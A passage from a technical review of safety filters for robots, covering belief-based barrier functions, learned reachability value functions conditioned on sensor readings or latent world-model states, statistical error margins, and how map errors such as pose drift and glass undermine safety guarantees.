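How much higher depends on how quickly the estimation error changes. If the error stays the same while the robot passes an obstacle at a constant distance, a run that is safe at one instant is safe at all of them, and the total risk is still 1.1%. If the robot instead faces 100 independent errors, each with a 1.1% risk, it fails in 67% of runs. Gradual random drift lies between these cases. *Safety Under Uncertainty (2023)* starts from a formula for a standard random drift w, or Wiener process, and a limit a:

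P(w stays below a until time T) = erf(a/√(2T)),

where erf is the error function. By this formula, the probability that the drift exceeds the limit at some time up to T is exactly twice the probability that it is above the limit at time T. From this result the paper develops a CBF that bounds the risk of any failure in a finite period.

*Filter-Based Abstractions for Safe Planning of Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound on the probability that a linear robot with Gaussian noise reaches its goal within a finite period without entering an obstacle. With a linear model and a fixed measurement schedule, the covariance at each step doesn't depend on the commands or the readings, so the method can compute it in advance and plan over the mean alone. It enlarges the obstacles by an error bound, divides the space into regions and bounds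 the probabilities of moving between them. An algorithm then finds the plan with the highest guaranteed probability of success. The method handled six state variables, but it produces a complete controller for one task, not a filter for an arbitrary controller.

For nonlinear robots, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extend belief CBFs to whole runs. Their problem is a reach-avoid POMDP: the robot has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states although it doesn't know exactly where it is. One module steers towards the goal, a second gathers information, and a safety filter corrects their command. The belief consists of N particles, each a possible state, so it need not be Gaussian. The filter works as follows:

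1. Record the smallest safety margin of each particle since the last measurement.
2. Rank the particles by this margin and select the best (N + 1)(1 − δ̄) of them, rounded up, where δ̄ is the acceptable risk between two measurements.
3. Find the command closest to the desired one that satisfies a CBF condition for every selected particle.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives the probability from the ranking. If the true state is another independent draw from the same distribution as the particles, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it ranks below the selected particles is at most δ̄. Because each particle's margin is a minimum over time, the guarantee covers the whole interval between two measurements.

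Over M such intervals, the probability that the robot stays safe is at least

(1 − δ̄)ᴹ.

With five measurements a second and δ̄ = 1%, this guarantee is only 60.5% after ten seconds. To guarantee 99% over ten seconds, δ̄ must be about 0.02%, and the ranking then needs around 5,000 particles. That many particles is feasible in real time, since Vahs and colleagues ran the filter 50 times a second with 8,000 particles on a real robot. But the filter then has to keep almost every particle safe, including unlikely ones, which leaves the robot less room to move.

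The proof also assumes that the particles are independent draws from the true belief, which is only approximately true for a finite number of particles. It further assumes that a suitable command always exists and that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The last assumption rules out the jump problem, which the researchers note they never saw in their simulations or experiments.

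In 100 simulated runs of each of two tasks, the robot reached the goal safely in 99% and 95% of runs. The best of the planners that search a tree of possible future beliefs did so in 56% and 0%. In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and with δ̄ = 1% it would not have moved from its initial belief. The researchers raised δ̄ to 10%, which lowers the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 50 measurements to about 0.5%, but the robot stayed safe in 87–97% of runs, depending on how strongly it prioritised gathering information.

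## Value functions that take the sensor reading as input

Estimation-aware reachability adds the robot's uncertainty to the inputs of V. A designer can similarly account for the surroundings by adding the sensor reading as an input, so that one function covers every arrangement of obstacles the sensor might detect. This observation-conditioned value function is a neural network. Before the robot sets off, a solver computes V for many maps, and the network learns to reproduce the results from the sensor reading. While the robot is moving, the filter only has to evaluate the network.

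### Why solve the problems in advance

The main advantage is speed. Derajić needed about one second on a graphics processor to compute the value function for one map for a robot with three state variables, and two seconds for a robot with five. The trained network took about 2 ms for either robot. Weekly and Bayen's faster solver narrows this gap, but mainly for robots with three or four state variables.

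A sensor reading contains far more numbers than the few parameters that Borquez and colleagues added to the state. Derajić tried feeding a single network the robot's state together with a map of 100 × 100 distances. The network had about 5.6 million weights, and a planner that had to evaluate it many times took 1.6 s to compute one plan. Derajić therefore uses a hypernetwork, a large network whose output is the weights of a small one. The large network runs once for each new map. The small one has about 3,600 weights and takes only the robot's state as input. With this design, the planner needed 5.5 ms. (Camera images contain even more numbers, and some methods first compress them with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change.)

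### A filter for a four-legged robot

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal built an observation-conditioned filter for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A solver could not handle the state of all its joints, so they model only its position and heading:

ṗₓ = v cos θ + wₓ, ṗ_y = v sin θ + w_y, θ̇ = ω + w_θ.

The filter controls the forward speed v, between 0 and 2 m/s, and the turning rate ω, up to 2 rad/s either way. A separate walking controller turns these commands into leg movements. The disturbance w represents everything the model leaves out, such as slipping feet.

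In this model the robot can stop instantly, so without a disturbance V would equal l. The allowance for imperfect stopping comes entirely from the bound on w. Suppose the robot faces a long wall and the disturbance can push it towards the wall at 0.5 m/s. The robot cannot walk backwards, so it has to turn until it can walk away faster than the disturbance pushes it. By then it has drifted 0.42 m, so V is 0.42 m less than the distance to the wall.

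The right disturbance bound depends on the floor and the walking controller, so the network takes it as an input, along with the robot's position, its heading and 100 LiDAR distances. While the robot walks, the filter estimates the bound by comparing the robot's actual movement over two seconds with the model's prediction. If the robot ends up 1 m from the predicted position, the estimated disturbance is 0.5 m/s. The filter collects such estimates for another two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound to the mean plus two standard deviations. On a slippery floor, the bound rises only after the robot has begun to slip.

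To train the network, Lin, Peng and Bansal generated 1,000 artificial environments of 10 × 10 m, each with one to ten round obstacles and random disturbance bounds. They computed V for each on a grid of 600,000 points. Then they placed the robot at various positions, simulated its LiDAR scan, and recorded V and its gradient at random states in the sensor's line of sight. They trained the network to match the gradient as well as V because the filter needs the gradient to choose a command. Generating the data took 35 minutes and training took eight hours on one graphics processor.

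The filter uses the predicted value V̂ as follows:

- if V̂ > 0.49 m, apply the controller's command;
- otherwise, apply the closest command that keeps V̂ from falling under the worst disturbance within the estimated bound.

The 0.49 m is a margin for the network's errors. If no command meets the condition, the filter may violate it at a high penalty.

### Results on simulated and real floors

In simulation, the robot had to cross an area with four randomly placed obstacles, with a payload and floor friction that differed from normal. The main baseline was Agile But Safe (ABS), an earlier system that combines a fast learned controller with its own safety switch. The value function in ABS is specific to that controller, so engineers must retrain it whenever the controller changes. The table shows the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision.

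| Controller | No filter | ABS switch | New filter without disturbance estimate | New filter without margin | Full new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS controller | 25% | 20% | 35% | 19% | 9% |
| Sampling planner | 28% | – | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| Heads straight for the goal | 80% | – | 79% | 55% | 8% |

Both the margin and the disturbance estimate were necessary. With the ABS controller, the filter was active 59% of the time and reduced the average speed from 2.10 to 1.22 m/s.

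Lin, Peng and Bansal tested five controllers on the real robot in an obstacle course, with ten runs each. With the filter, 47 of the 50 runs reached the goal and one ended in a collision; without it, 19 reached the goal. They then laid an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. With the filter, the robot still reached the goal in 40 runs and collided in nine; without it, the robot reached the goal in two. The ABS switch, protecting its own controller, succeeded in nine of ten runs on the normal floor but only two of ten on the slippery one.

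The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to disturbances beyond the estimated bound, the delay before the estimate responds, and errors in the network. The robot could get through narrow corridors only after the researchers ignored all LiDAR readings outside a 90° cone in front of it and removed the 0.49 m margin. They believe that full scans of a corridor differed too much from the training scans, which contained no walls. The margin alone would also have been a problem, because every point in a passage less than 0.98 m wide is within 0.49 m of a wall, so an accurate V̂ can never exceed the margin.

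*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) applies the idea to racing. Its network takes as input the vehicle's state and the edges of the track over the next 254 m, which the car covers in five seconds at top speed. The network first condenses the 1,016 coordinates of these edges into 64 numbers. The method is meant to work on different tracks, but the software calculates the edges from the car's position on the track instead of detecting them with a sensor.

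### Learning only the correction

A network that predicts V directly can make any kind of mistake, including a positive value inside an obstacle that the robot has plainly detected. Derajić rules out this mistake through the form of the function. V is never greater than l, so the difference between them is never negative. The network learns only this difference, the residual r, and the filter subtracts it from the signed distance:

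V̂(x) = l(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0.

For the braking robot, the correct residual is the braking distance v²/(2a). The last step of the network computes log(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every number z, so r cannot be negative whatever the network has learned. The proof that V̂ excludes the obstacles takes two lines:

1. Since r(x) ≥ 0, V̂(x) ≤ l(x) everywhere.
2. Inside an obstacle on the map, l(x) ≤ 0, so V̂(x) ≤ 0.

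This does not prove that the robot can stay in the remaining set. At 1.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the braking robot has a correct residual of 2 m and a V of −0.5 m. If the network predicts a residual of 1 m, V̂ is 0.5 m and the filter lets the robot continue, although it can no longer avoid the wall. Even a network that always predicted a residual close to zero would meet the conditions of the proof, and the filter would then check little more than the distance. To exclude every state from which the robot cannot avoid the wall, r would have to be at least as large as the correct residual everywhere.

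Derajić trained the static version for a ground robot on 20,000 distance maps, made by rotating and mirroring 2,500 maps from a simulated warehouse. Computing the value functions for all of them took 1.17 hours. The filter only needs values close to the robot, so training used the central 16 × 16 cells of each solution, which reduced the data by a factor of 39. Training also gave more weight to errors near V = 0, where they can change whether a state is classified as safe. In a related network for a planner, this weighting reduced the share of states wrongly marked safe from 2.0% to 1.6%.

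In the quadrotor simulations, the controller steered straight towards the goal, and only the filter handled obstacle avoidance. Derajić ran 200 scenes with obstacles of the size used in training and 200 with obstacles of other sizes. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Filter | Familiar sizes | Other sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Network predicting V directly | 90.5% | 88.5% |
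| Hand-tuned CBF | 58.5% | 45.0% |

A delivery robot moving at constant speed among real obstacles completed all ten runs with each network. Without a filter, the best planner completed seven and a planner that only checked distances completed two. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

These results support learning from reachability solutions, but they provide little evidence about the residual design, since the difference at familiar sizes is two runs in 200. The argument for the residual is its exclusion property, which holds on every map, including untested ones.

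Derajić states that this guarantee protects against errors in the learned residual but not against errors in perception. Derajić did not verify that the network satisfies the CBF condition everywhere, and the filter may relax the condition when no command meets it. During a run on the real robot, V̂ briefly became negative, but the robot avoided a collision because the map showed every obstacle slightly larger than it was. A full guarantee would require a static environment, an accurate model, an exactly known state, and proof that the predicted safe set lies inside the true one and that a suitable command always exists.

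### Testing a stop against every LiDAR point

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) instead tests directly whether the robot can still stop, using a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. Its filter turns each of 120 LiDAR readings into an obstacle point. It then predicts the robot's path over the next four seconds if it began to stop now, and checks at 20 moments that every point lies outside an ellipse around the robot's body, which gives 2,400 conditions. Further conditions require an extra 0.6 m of clearance once the robot has stopped.

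The filter combines the conditions into one with a smooth minimum. If cᵢ is the margin by which condition i holds, then

−(1/κ) log Σ e^(−κcᵢ) ≤ min cᵢ,

so every condition holds if the left side is positive. The constant κ sets how close the two sides are. With a single condition, a formula gives the smallest correction to the command. The whole calculation took 2.5 ms, compared with 30.5 ms when an optimiser handled the conditions separately.

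Like the fallback filter of van Wijk and colleagues, this test checks only one manoeuvre. A robot that could swerve round an obstacle but not stop in front of it fails the test, even though it is safe according to the exact V. The advantage is that the test does not use a learned value function, which could be wrong.

The test still depends on the model, which overestimates how hard the robot can brake. From 2 m/s, the modelled robot stops within 0.25 m and initially decelerates at 16 m/s². On a level floor with a friction coefficient of 1, its feet could produce at most 9.8 m/s². The extra clearance can absorb some of this error, but it also prevents a robot that meets all the conditions from entering a gap narrower than about 2 m.

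Cinun and Hu trained the robot's navigation controller with the filter switched on, so their results measure the two together. In three unfamiliar simulated layouts, each less like the training layouts than the last, the robot reached its goal in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of runs. With a comparable filter that checked only the present moment, it succeeded in 69.0%, 48.4% and 33.8%. A real robot using SAFTER reached its goal in 22 of 30 runs in one layout and 23 of 30 in another. Cinun and Hu limit their guarantee to their simplified model and the points in the current scan. It doesn't cover hidden obstacles, moving obstacles, sensor noise, or the time between checks.

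### What a scan leaves out

A LiDAR scan shows only the nearest surface in each direction, so the designer of a learned value function must decide what to assume in the training data about the space behind those surfaces.

Lin, Peng and Bansal computed V from the complete environment, including obstacles that the simulated scan could not detect. They trained the network only on visible states, but a hidden obstacle can lower the value of a visible state next to it. Suppose two training environments produce the same scan, and V at some visible state is −0.2 m in the first and 0.6 m in the second. The network receives the same input for both, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.2 m. This marks the state as safe, although it is unsafe in the first environment. The 0.49 m margin would catch this error. But the prediction for states near hidden space depends on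 how often the training environments had an obstacle there, and a real building may be more cluttered.

Derajić avoids the averaging by computing V from the observed map alone, so each map has one correct V. Obstacles the robot has not yet detected therefore do not affect V.

A designer could also follow the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues and treat all hidden space as an obstacle when computing V. This would be cautious, but the hidden space changes with the robot's position, so the solver would have to compute a new solution for every simulated scan. Lin, Peng and Bansal, by contrast, could use one solution for many scans of the same environment.

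V̂ can jump when the next scan reveals something new. The filter's condition limits how fast V̂ may fall as the robot moves, but it doesn't limit changes caused by new information in a scan. Suppose the braking robot rounds a corner at 2 m/s with 3 m of apparently free space ahead, so that V is 1 m. If the next scan reveals a box 1.5 m ahead that a shelf had hidden, V drops to −0.5 m and the robot can no longer stop in time. Under the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, the robot would have slowed down earlier.

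Derajić gives a condition under which a new obstacle leaves enough room. Let ρ be the distance from the robot to the edge of its map, v_max its top speed, Δt the time between maps, and b the greatest distance that the backward reachable tube extends beyond an obstacle. The condition is

ρ − v_max Δt > b.

In the ground-robot simulation, ρ was 3 m and the robot moved 0.05 m between maps, so a new obstacle was at least 2.95 m away. The robot could not brake and needed about 2 m to turn away from a flat wall, which left almost 1 m to spare. Derajić notes that an inner corner between two shelves could require more room.

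The condition assumes that new obstacles appear only at the edge of the map, so it does not cover the box behind the shelf. It also treats each obstacle separately. The robot might be able to avoid one obstacle by turning left and another by turning right, but be unable to avoid both at once. Derajić therefore concludes that the filter must check the robot's state whenever the map changes, or keep an extra margin.

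### Checking a learned value function with statistics

A designer can measure the network's errors wherever a solver can compute the correct V. Lin, Peng and Bansal obtained their 0.49 m margin this way. They drew N = 10 million random test cases from environments that they had not used for training, and calculated by how much the network overestimated V in each. Then they looked for a margin δ that the overestimate would exceed in at most a share ε of all cases. To find it, take the largest number k that satisfies

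Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. The left side is the probability that k or fewer test cases exceed the margin if each does so with probability ε. Choose δ so that exactly k test cases exceed it. The result can be wrong only if the sample happens to be unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most β.

For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹², k is about 97,800, so the margin is the overestimate that 97,800 of the ten million cases exceed. The researchers found these margins:

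| Share of cases allowed to exceed the margin | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 m |
| 1% | 0.49 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m |

Two statistical methods lead to this formula. Conformal prediction, which Vahs and colleagues used to rank particles, here ranks the network's errors. Scenario optimisation looks for the smallest margin that works for all test cases except k, and then bounds how often that margin fails in new cases. (Engineers can also use conformal prediction to calibrate an obstacle detector.)

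The 1% is a share of randomly chosen states, not of runs. A robot doesn't visit states at random, and if its goal is behind an obstacle, it may repeatedly go to the places where the network is least accurate. The check also doesn't show that the filter's commands keep the robot safe, since it tests the predicted values but not their gradients.

The guarantee is even less informative about a new building. The ten million test cases came from only 100 environments, so the 1% applies to states in those environments. To learn about new environments, the designer has to count environments instead of states. If the network passed a test in all 100, the designer could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 3% of new environments generated by the same program. That program placed round obstacles in open space, but a real building has walls and corridors. Lin, Peng and Bansal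 accept that their guarantee doesn't carry over to the real world.

Repeating the check in the building itself would require the correct V, and therefore a complete map. With such a map, the filter could use the solver's result directly. Test runs are more practical because collisions can be observed without knowing V, and Derajić suggests using simulated runs to calculate statistical margins. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs in a building end in a collision, the robot must complete 299 independent runs without one.

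## Safety filters built on learned latent states

The filters described so far need a state that an engineer can write down, such as position, heading and speed, and most also need the distance to the nearest obstacle. Some hazards cannot be described in these terms. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, whether any spill depends on where the sweets lie, how the bag folds and where the gripper holds it. There is no practical equation for this motion, but people can easily recognise a spill in a photograph.

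In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use neural networks to learn the state, the dynamics and the failure set from recorded camera images. They then run the reachability calculation on the learned state, called a latent state, which is a list of numbers that a network produces by compressing the sensor readings.

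### Reachability inside a world model

A latent safety filter has three learned parts besides the value function:

- An encoder turns the camera images and the arm's own position readings into a latent state z.
- The latent dynamics predict the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. Together with the encoder they form a world model.
- A failure classifier l(z) takes the place of the failure function. It learns from labelled images to give a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures.

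The value function solves the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }.

This is the step-by-step counterpart of the HJ variational inequality. The closest approach to failure is either the present margin or the best margin the robot can still achieve after its next action. In practice, the researchers add a discount factor so that training converges. The latent state for the bag has about 98,000 numbers, too many for a grid, so they use reinforcement learning to find V and the safe action by trial and error. All the trials take place in sequences that the world model generates (its "imagination"), so this stage causes no real spills.

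Unlike ordinary reachability, the equation has no worst-case disturbance, and E averages over the world model's predictions. If an action leads to V = 0.5 with a probability of 90% and to V = −1 otherwise, the average is 0.35 and the action counts as safe. The values also have no physical unit, because the classifier learns only the sign and a nominal margin, so a V of 0.3 doesn't mean a margin of 30 cm.

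Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car, for which a grid solver could compute the correct answer. The latent filter, working from images, wrongly marked 0.3% of states as safe, compared with 1.1% for a network that received the exact state. In a simulated task with closely spaced blocks, V turned negative when the blocks began to tip, 14 steps before the classifier labeled them as fallen. A block fell in 20% of runs with the filter and 36% without it.

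On a real robot arm, a deliberately poor controller spilled sweets from a bag of Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and only one sweet fell in three of those. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder detected the resemblance between the bags, but the latent dynamics model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves.

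### Choosing the constraint during operation

The classifier fixes the meaning of failure before the robot starts work. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user supply it later, as a picture of an unwanted outcome. Their value network takes two inputs, the current latent state z and the latent state z_c of the picture. The failure function is

l(z; z_c) = −sim(z, z_c),

where sim measures how similar the two are in the respects that matter for safety. States count as failures if l is below a threshold, which the researchers calibrate on pairs of images that a user would consider similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the unwanted outcome.

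In the car simulation, the safe control avoided the failure set from 92.4% of the starting states where escape was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. On a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, the network also detected a forbidden region between two others, which three separately trained filters all missed.

The method covers only constraints that resemble images in the training data. It also needs to learn which similarities matter. Agrawal and colleagues trained it to do this with labelled object positions. Without that step, the success rate in the car simulation fell to 83.6%.

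### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car driving into a region the data didn't cover. The world model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe, so a filter based on it would have let the car continue.

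Their filter, UNISafe, treats such unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks with different starting weights learn to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The filter measures the disagreement u, excluding the randomness that each network predicts on its own, and uses the failure function

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling constant. This is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The value function then steers the robot away from both. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, but they have only familiar data to calibrate it with. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, and says nothing about how many unfamiliar ones it misses.

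In 1,000 simulated runs of a task in which an arm pulls a block from a stack, 20% of runs failed with UNISafe, compared with 30% with the ordinary latent filter. More runs went unfinished with UNISafe (8% versus 1%), and it was active more often (38% of the time versus 7%).

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the car simulation in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It derives a radius q from recent errors and uses the smallest value of V within q of the prediction. In tests on a real arm with delayed camera images, this filter prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative.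 However, it can react only after it observes an error, and Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee.

### When the latent state omits the hazard

These methods look for errors in what the latent state represents. They assume that it contains whatever decides whether the robot is safe.

A classical belief state tracks every variable the designer lists. Suppose a robot without a thermometer has to keep a pan of wax below 72 °C. The wax starts at 60 °C and warms by at most 1 °C a minute. If the designer lists temperature, the belief state includes the possibility that the wax is at 72 °C after twelve minutes, so a filter over beliefs would lift the pan before then. A learned latent state is instead trained to keep information that helps predict the recorded observations. If the temperature doesn't show in those observations, the latent state may contain neither the temperature nor any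 uncertainty about it.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025, revised in October 2026), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish two ways in which a latent filter can fail. In an estimation gap, which they call a known unknown, the observations don't show whether the robot is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, which they call an unknown unknown, the observations show a failure once it has happened but give no reliable warning beforehand.

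Their experiment on estimation gaps used real wax with the same 72 °C limit. The controller held the pan on a hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. A filter with a colour camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to do so in 85% of trials.

The colour-only filter tended to take over before the limit, but its supposedly safe action usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan helps. In 14.9% of cases on recorded motions, the model predicted overheating that did not occur, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared.

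A simulation of a vehicle on a hot surface produced an even clearer failure. The colour image showed burn marks only after the vehicle had left the surface, so the colour-only filter learned to stop on the surface, and the vehicle overheated.

### Measuring and closing an estimation gap

Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before the robot is deployed. Let Y be the safety label and X an observation. Their mutual information is

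I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing the observation. Divided by H(Y), the result runs from 0, when the observation is useless, to 1, when it settles the question. For the wax, the colour camera scored 0.221 and the infrared camera 0.801.

The colour camera looked much better when measured by accuracy, at 87% compared with 97%. If only 10% of observations are unsafe, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is right 90% of the time, even though its predictions have zero mutual information with the true labels.

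A simple classifier on the encoder's output is used to estimate H(Y | X), and it can only overestimate it. A low score may therefore mean that the classifier missed information the output contained. The test also needs correct labels, which for the wax came from the infrared camera. An engineer who never thought of temperature would not have these labels and could not run the test.

The remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The encoder receives colour images, but the world model must reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. The mutual information stayed low, at 0.15, because the colour images contained no more information than before, but the robot now lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

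With this remedy, the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than it did with infrared input. Assuming a linear infrared scale, it took over at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. With infrared input, it took over at about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The remedy suits this task because lifting the pan prevents overheating at any temperature. If the right action depended on the temperature, as it would if the wax also had to stay liquid, a filter that can't measure temperature still couldn't determine which action to take.

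### Rice in an opaque bottle

To study prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and counted more than five spilled grains as a failure. A colour camera scored 0.962 on the mutual-information test because it shows the spill clearly, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. A touch sensor on the gripper's finger provides some evidence of that.

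Here the filter simulates the controller's next 16 actions in the world model and switches to a fallback if the predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold. The researchers first recorded these predictions in 50 runs with a full bottle, without letting the filter intervene. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so only once.

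The second diagnostic compares such predictions with what happened in recorded runs. The two models performed almost equally well across all recordings because most outcomes were easy to predict. When they disagreed, the model with touch was correct about 75% of the time.

The remedy was to lower the threshold. Using conformal prediction on the 50 spills, the researchers chose thresholds that should let through about 12% of spills. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and only 0.02 for the colour-only model. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

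| Filter | Spills with a full bottle | Pours allowed with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters were about equally safe, but the colour-only filter blocked 82% of harmless pours. It allowed almost the same share of pours whether the bottle was full or empty, as expected if it can't tell the difference.

### Why monitoring cannot always reveal the gap

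Cao and Bansal's filter reacts to prediction errors, but a variable can be missing from the latent state without causing any. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a simulated cart that moves along a track to balance a pole. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of rotation and discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the discarded variables have no effect on the pole, so the latent model can predict the pole's motion exactly.

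They compared two runs with the same initial pole angle. One cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and the other started 1.5 m from the middle, moving at 0.5 m/s. Both runs produced identical latent states and commands throughout, yet one cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A monitor that receives only the latent states and commands cannot distinguish the two runs.

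Mootz and colleagues prove that no latent safety certificate may exist when three conditions hold together: the missing variable leaves no trace in the latent state, it grows without limit, and safety keeps falling as it grows. In other cases, a finite margin may be enough. For each latent state z, choose one reference state x_z that produces it, and let h be the true safety margin. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest amount by which h can fall below h(x_z) among the reachable states that produce the same z. The true margin is then at least

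h(x_z) − D(z).

Suppose the wax looks the same in images at every temperature from 60 to 77 °C. With 60 °C as the reference, h is 12 °C and D is 17 °C, so the guaranteed margin, h − D, is −5 °C and the filter can't certify such an image as safe. D depends on what the encoder discards, unlike a bound on estimation error, which shrinks with a better sensor.

### How many safe actions a latent filter refuses

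The rice experiment showed that a filter can meet its safety target by refusing most actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures how much of this refusal the latent state itself makes necessary. It sorts recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. If a cell contains 95 safe actions and five dangerous ones, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 100 to stop the five. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. Such a filter must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded dangerous action.

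An experiment tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. All three used the same planner, and their trained classifiers had thresholds calibrated to accept 2% of dangerous actions.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
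| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The refusal rates are below the overlap because the classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%.

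The planner's latent state did not retain the block, even though the block was visible in the camera images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter using that latent state never both accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one. The filter with the separate encoder did both in 86% of pairs. A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discarded, but it could not have recovered the wax temperature, because the colour images did not show it.

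The 2% target did not reveal this failure because it applies to all dangerous actions together, and most of them involved walls. A filter could therefore meet the target while accepting 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block.

These results come from one simulated maze, and the latent state is not the only cause of rejected safe actions. A classifier that received the full state, including the block's position, rejected 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier with the separate encoder. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on random actions, so the 2% bound does not yet extend to the actions a planner proposes.

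## When the map marks an obstacle as free space

In the maze experiment, the filter let dangerous actions through because the planner's latent state had stopped representing the block. An ordinary obstacle map can also lose an object. The 2019 proof by Bajcsy and colleagues then doesn't apply, because it assumes that known free space contains no obstacles. The solver, the updates and the filter still work as designed, so nothing in the software indicates that the guarantee no longer holds.

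Newer certificates often share this premise. *SCOPE* (2026), for example, proves that a robot's whole body, plus a safety margin, stays inside known free space as it moves. This guarantee is about the map, so it holds in the actual building only if the map is right.

### What one false free cell can do

Suppose a table leg fills a single 5 cm cell of the map, the map marks that cell as free, and the next obstacle is a wall 3 m behind the leg. The braking robot is moving towards the leg at 2 m/s and is 0.5 m from it, or 3.5 m from the wall. The solver computes a value of 1.5 m for this state, but the correct value is −1.5 m. The filter therefore lets the planner's command through, and the robot hits the leg at full speed.

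A false free cell in the middle of a wall does much less harm. The cells around it are still marked as occupied, so l is only 2.5 cm at the cell's centre, and V is positive there only for a robot that has almost stopped. The dangerous errors remove a thin object entirely or move a whole surface. If the map puts a wall 0.4 m too far away, the robot starts braking 1.6 m from the wall instead of 2 m and hits it at about 0.9 m/s.

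### Drift, missed detections and glass

Pose drift can move a whole wall on the map in this way. The mapping software places each sensor reading using the robot's estimated pose (its position and orientation), and the error in this estimate grows as the robot travels. *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (Agrawal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites translation errors below 1% for modern systems. An error of 1% is 0.4 m after 40 m of travel. Orientation errors displace distant obstacles more than near ones, and an error of one degree moves a wall 10 m away by 17 cm. The belief filter of Paudel and Borquez does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the obstacles are in the right place and only the robot's state is uncertain.

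The map can also mark an obstacle as free space because a neural network fails to detect a chair in plain view or draws too small a box around it. These errors often depend on the viewpoint, so observing the chair from another position may correct them.

Scanning again may not help when the obstacle is glass. A depth sensor can measure the distance to whatever is behind a glass door, and the software then marks the whole line of sight as free, including the door. Stereo cameras have similar trouble with featureless walls. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) simulates three problems, first separately and then together: a LiDAR that misses glass 18.8% of the time, hidden obstacles, and a position error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

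A running union of free space never removes anything, so a single wrong scan can make any of these errors permanent, however many later scans contradict it. Taking the largest distance measured in any frame has the same effect. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026) merges its camera frames this way and reports that pose errors then erode the obstacles. To counter this, it adds a safety margin that grows with the age of the frame, so older frames contribute less free space.

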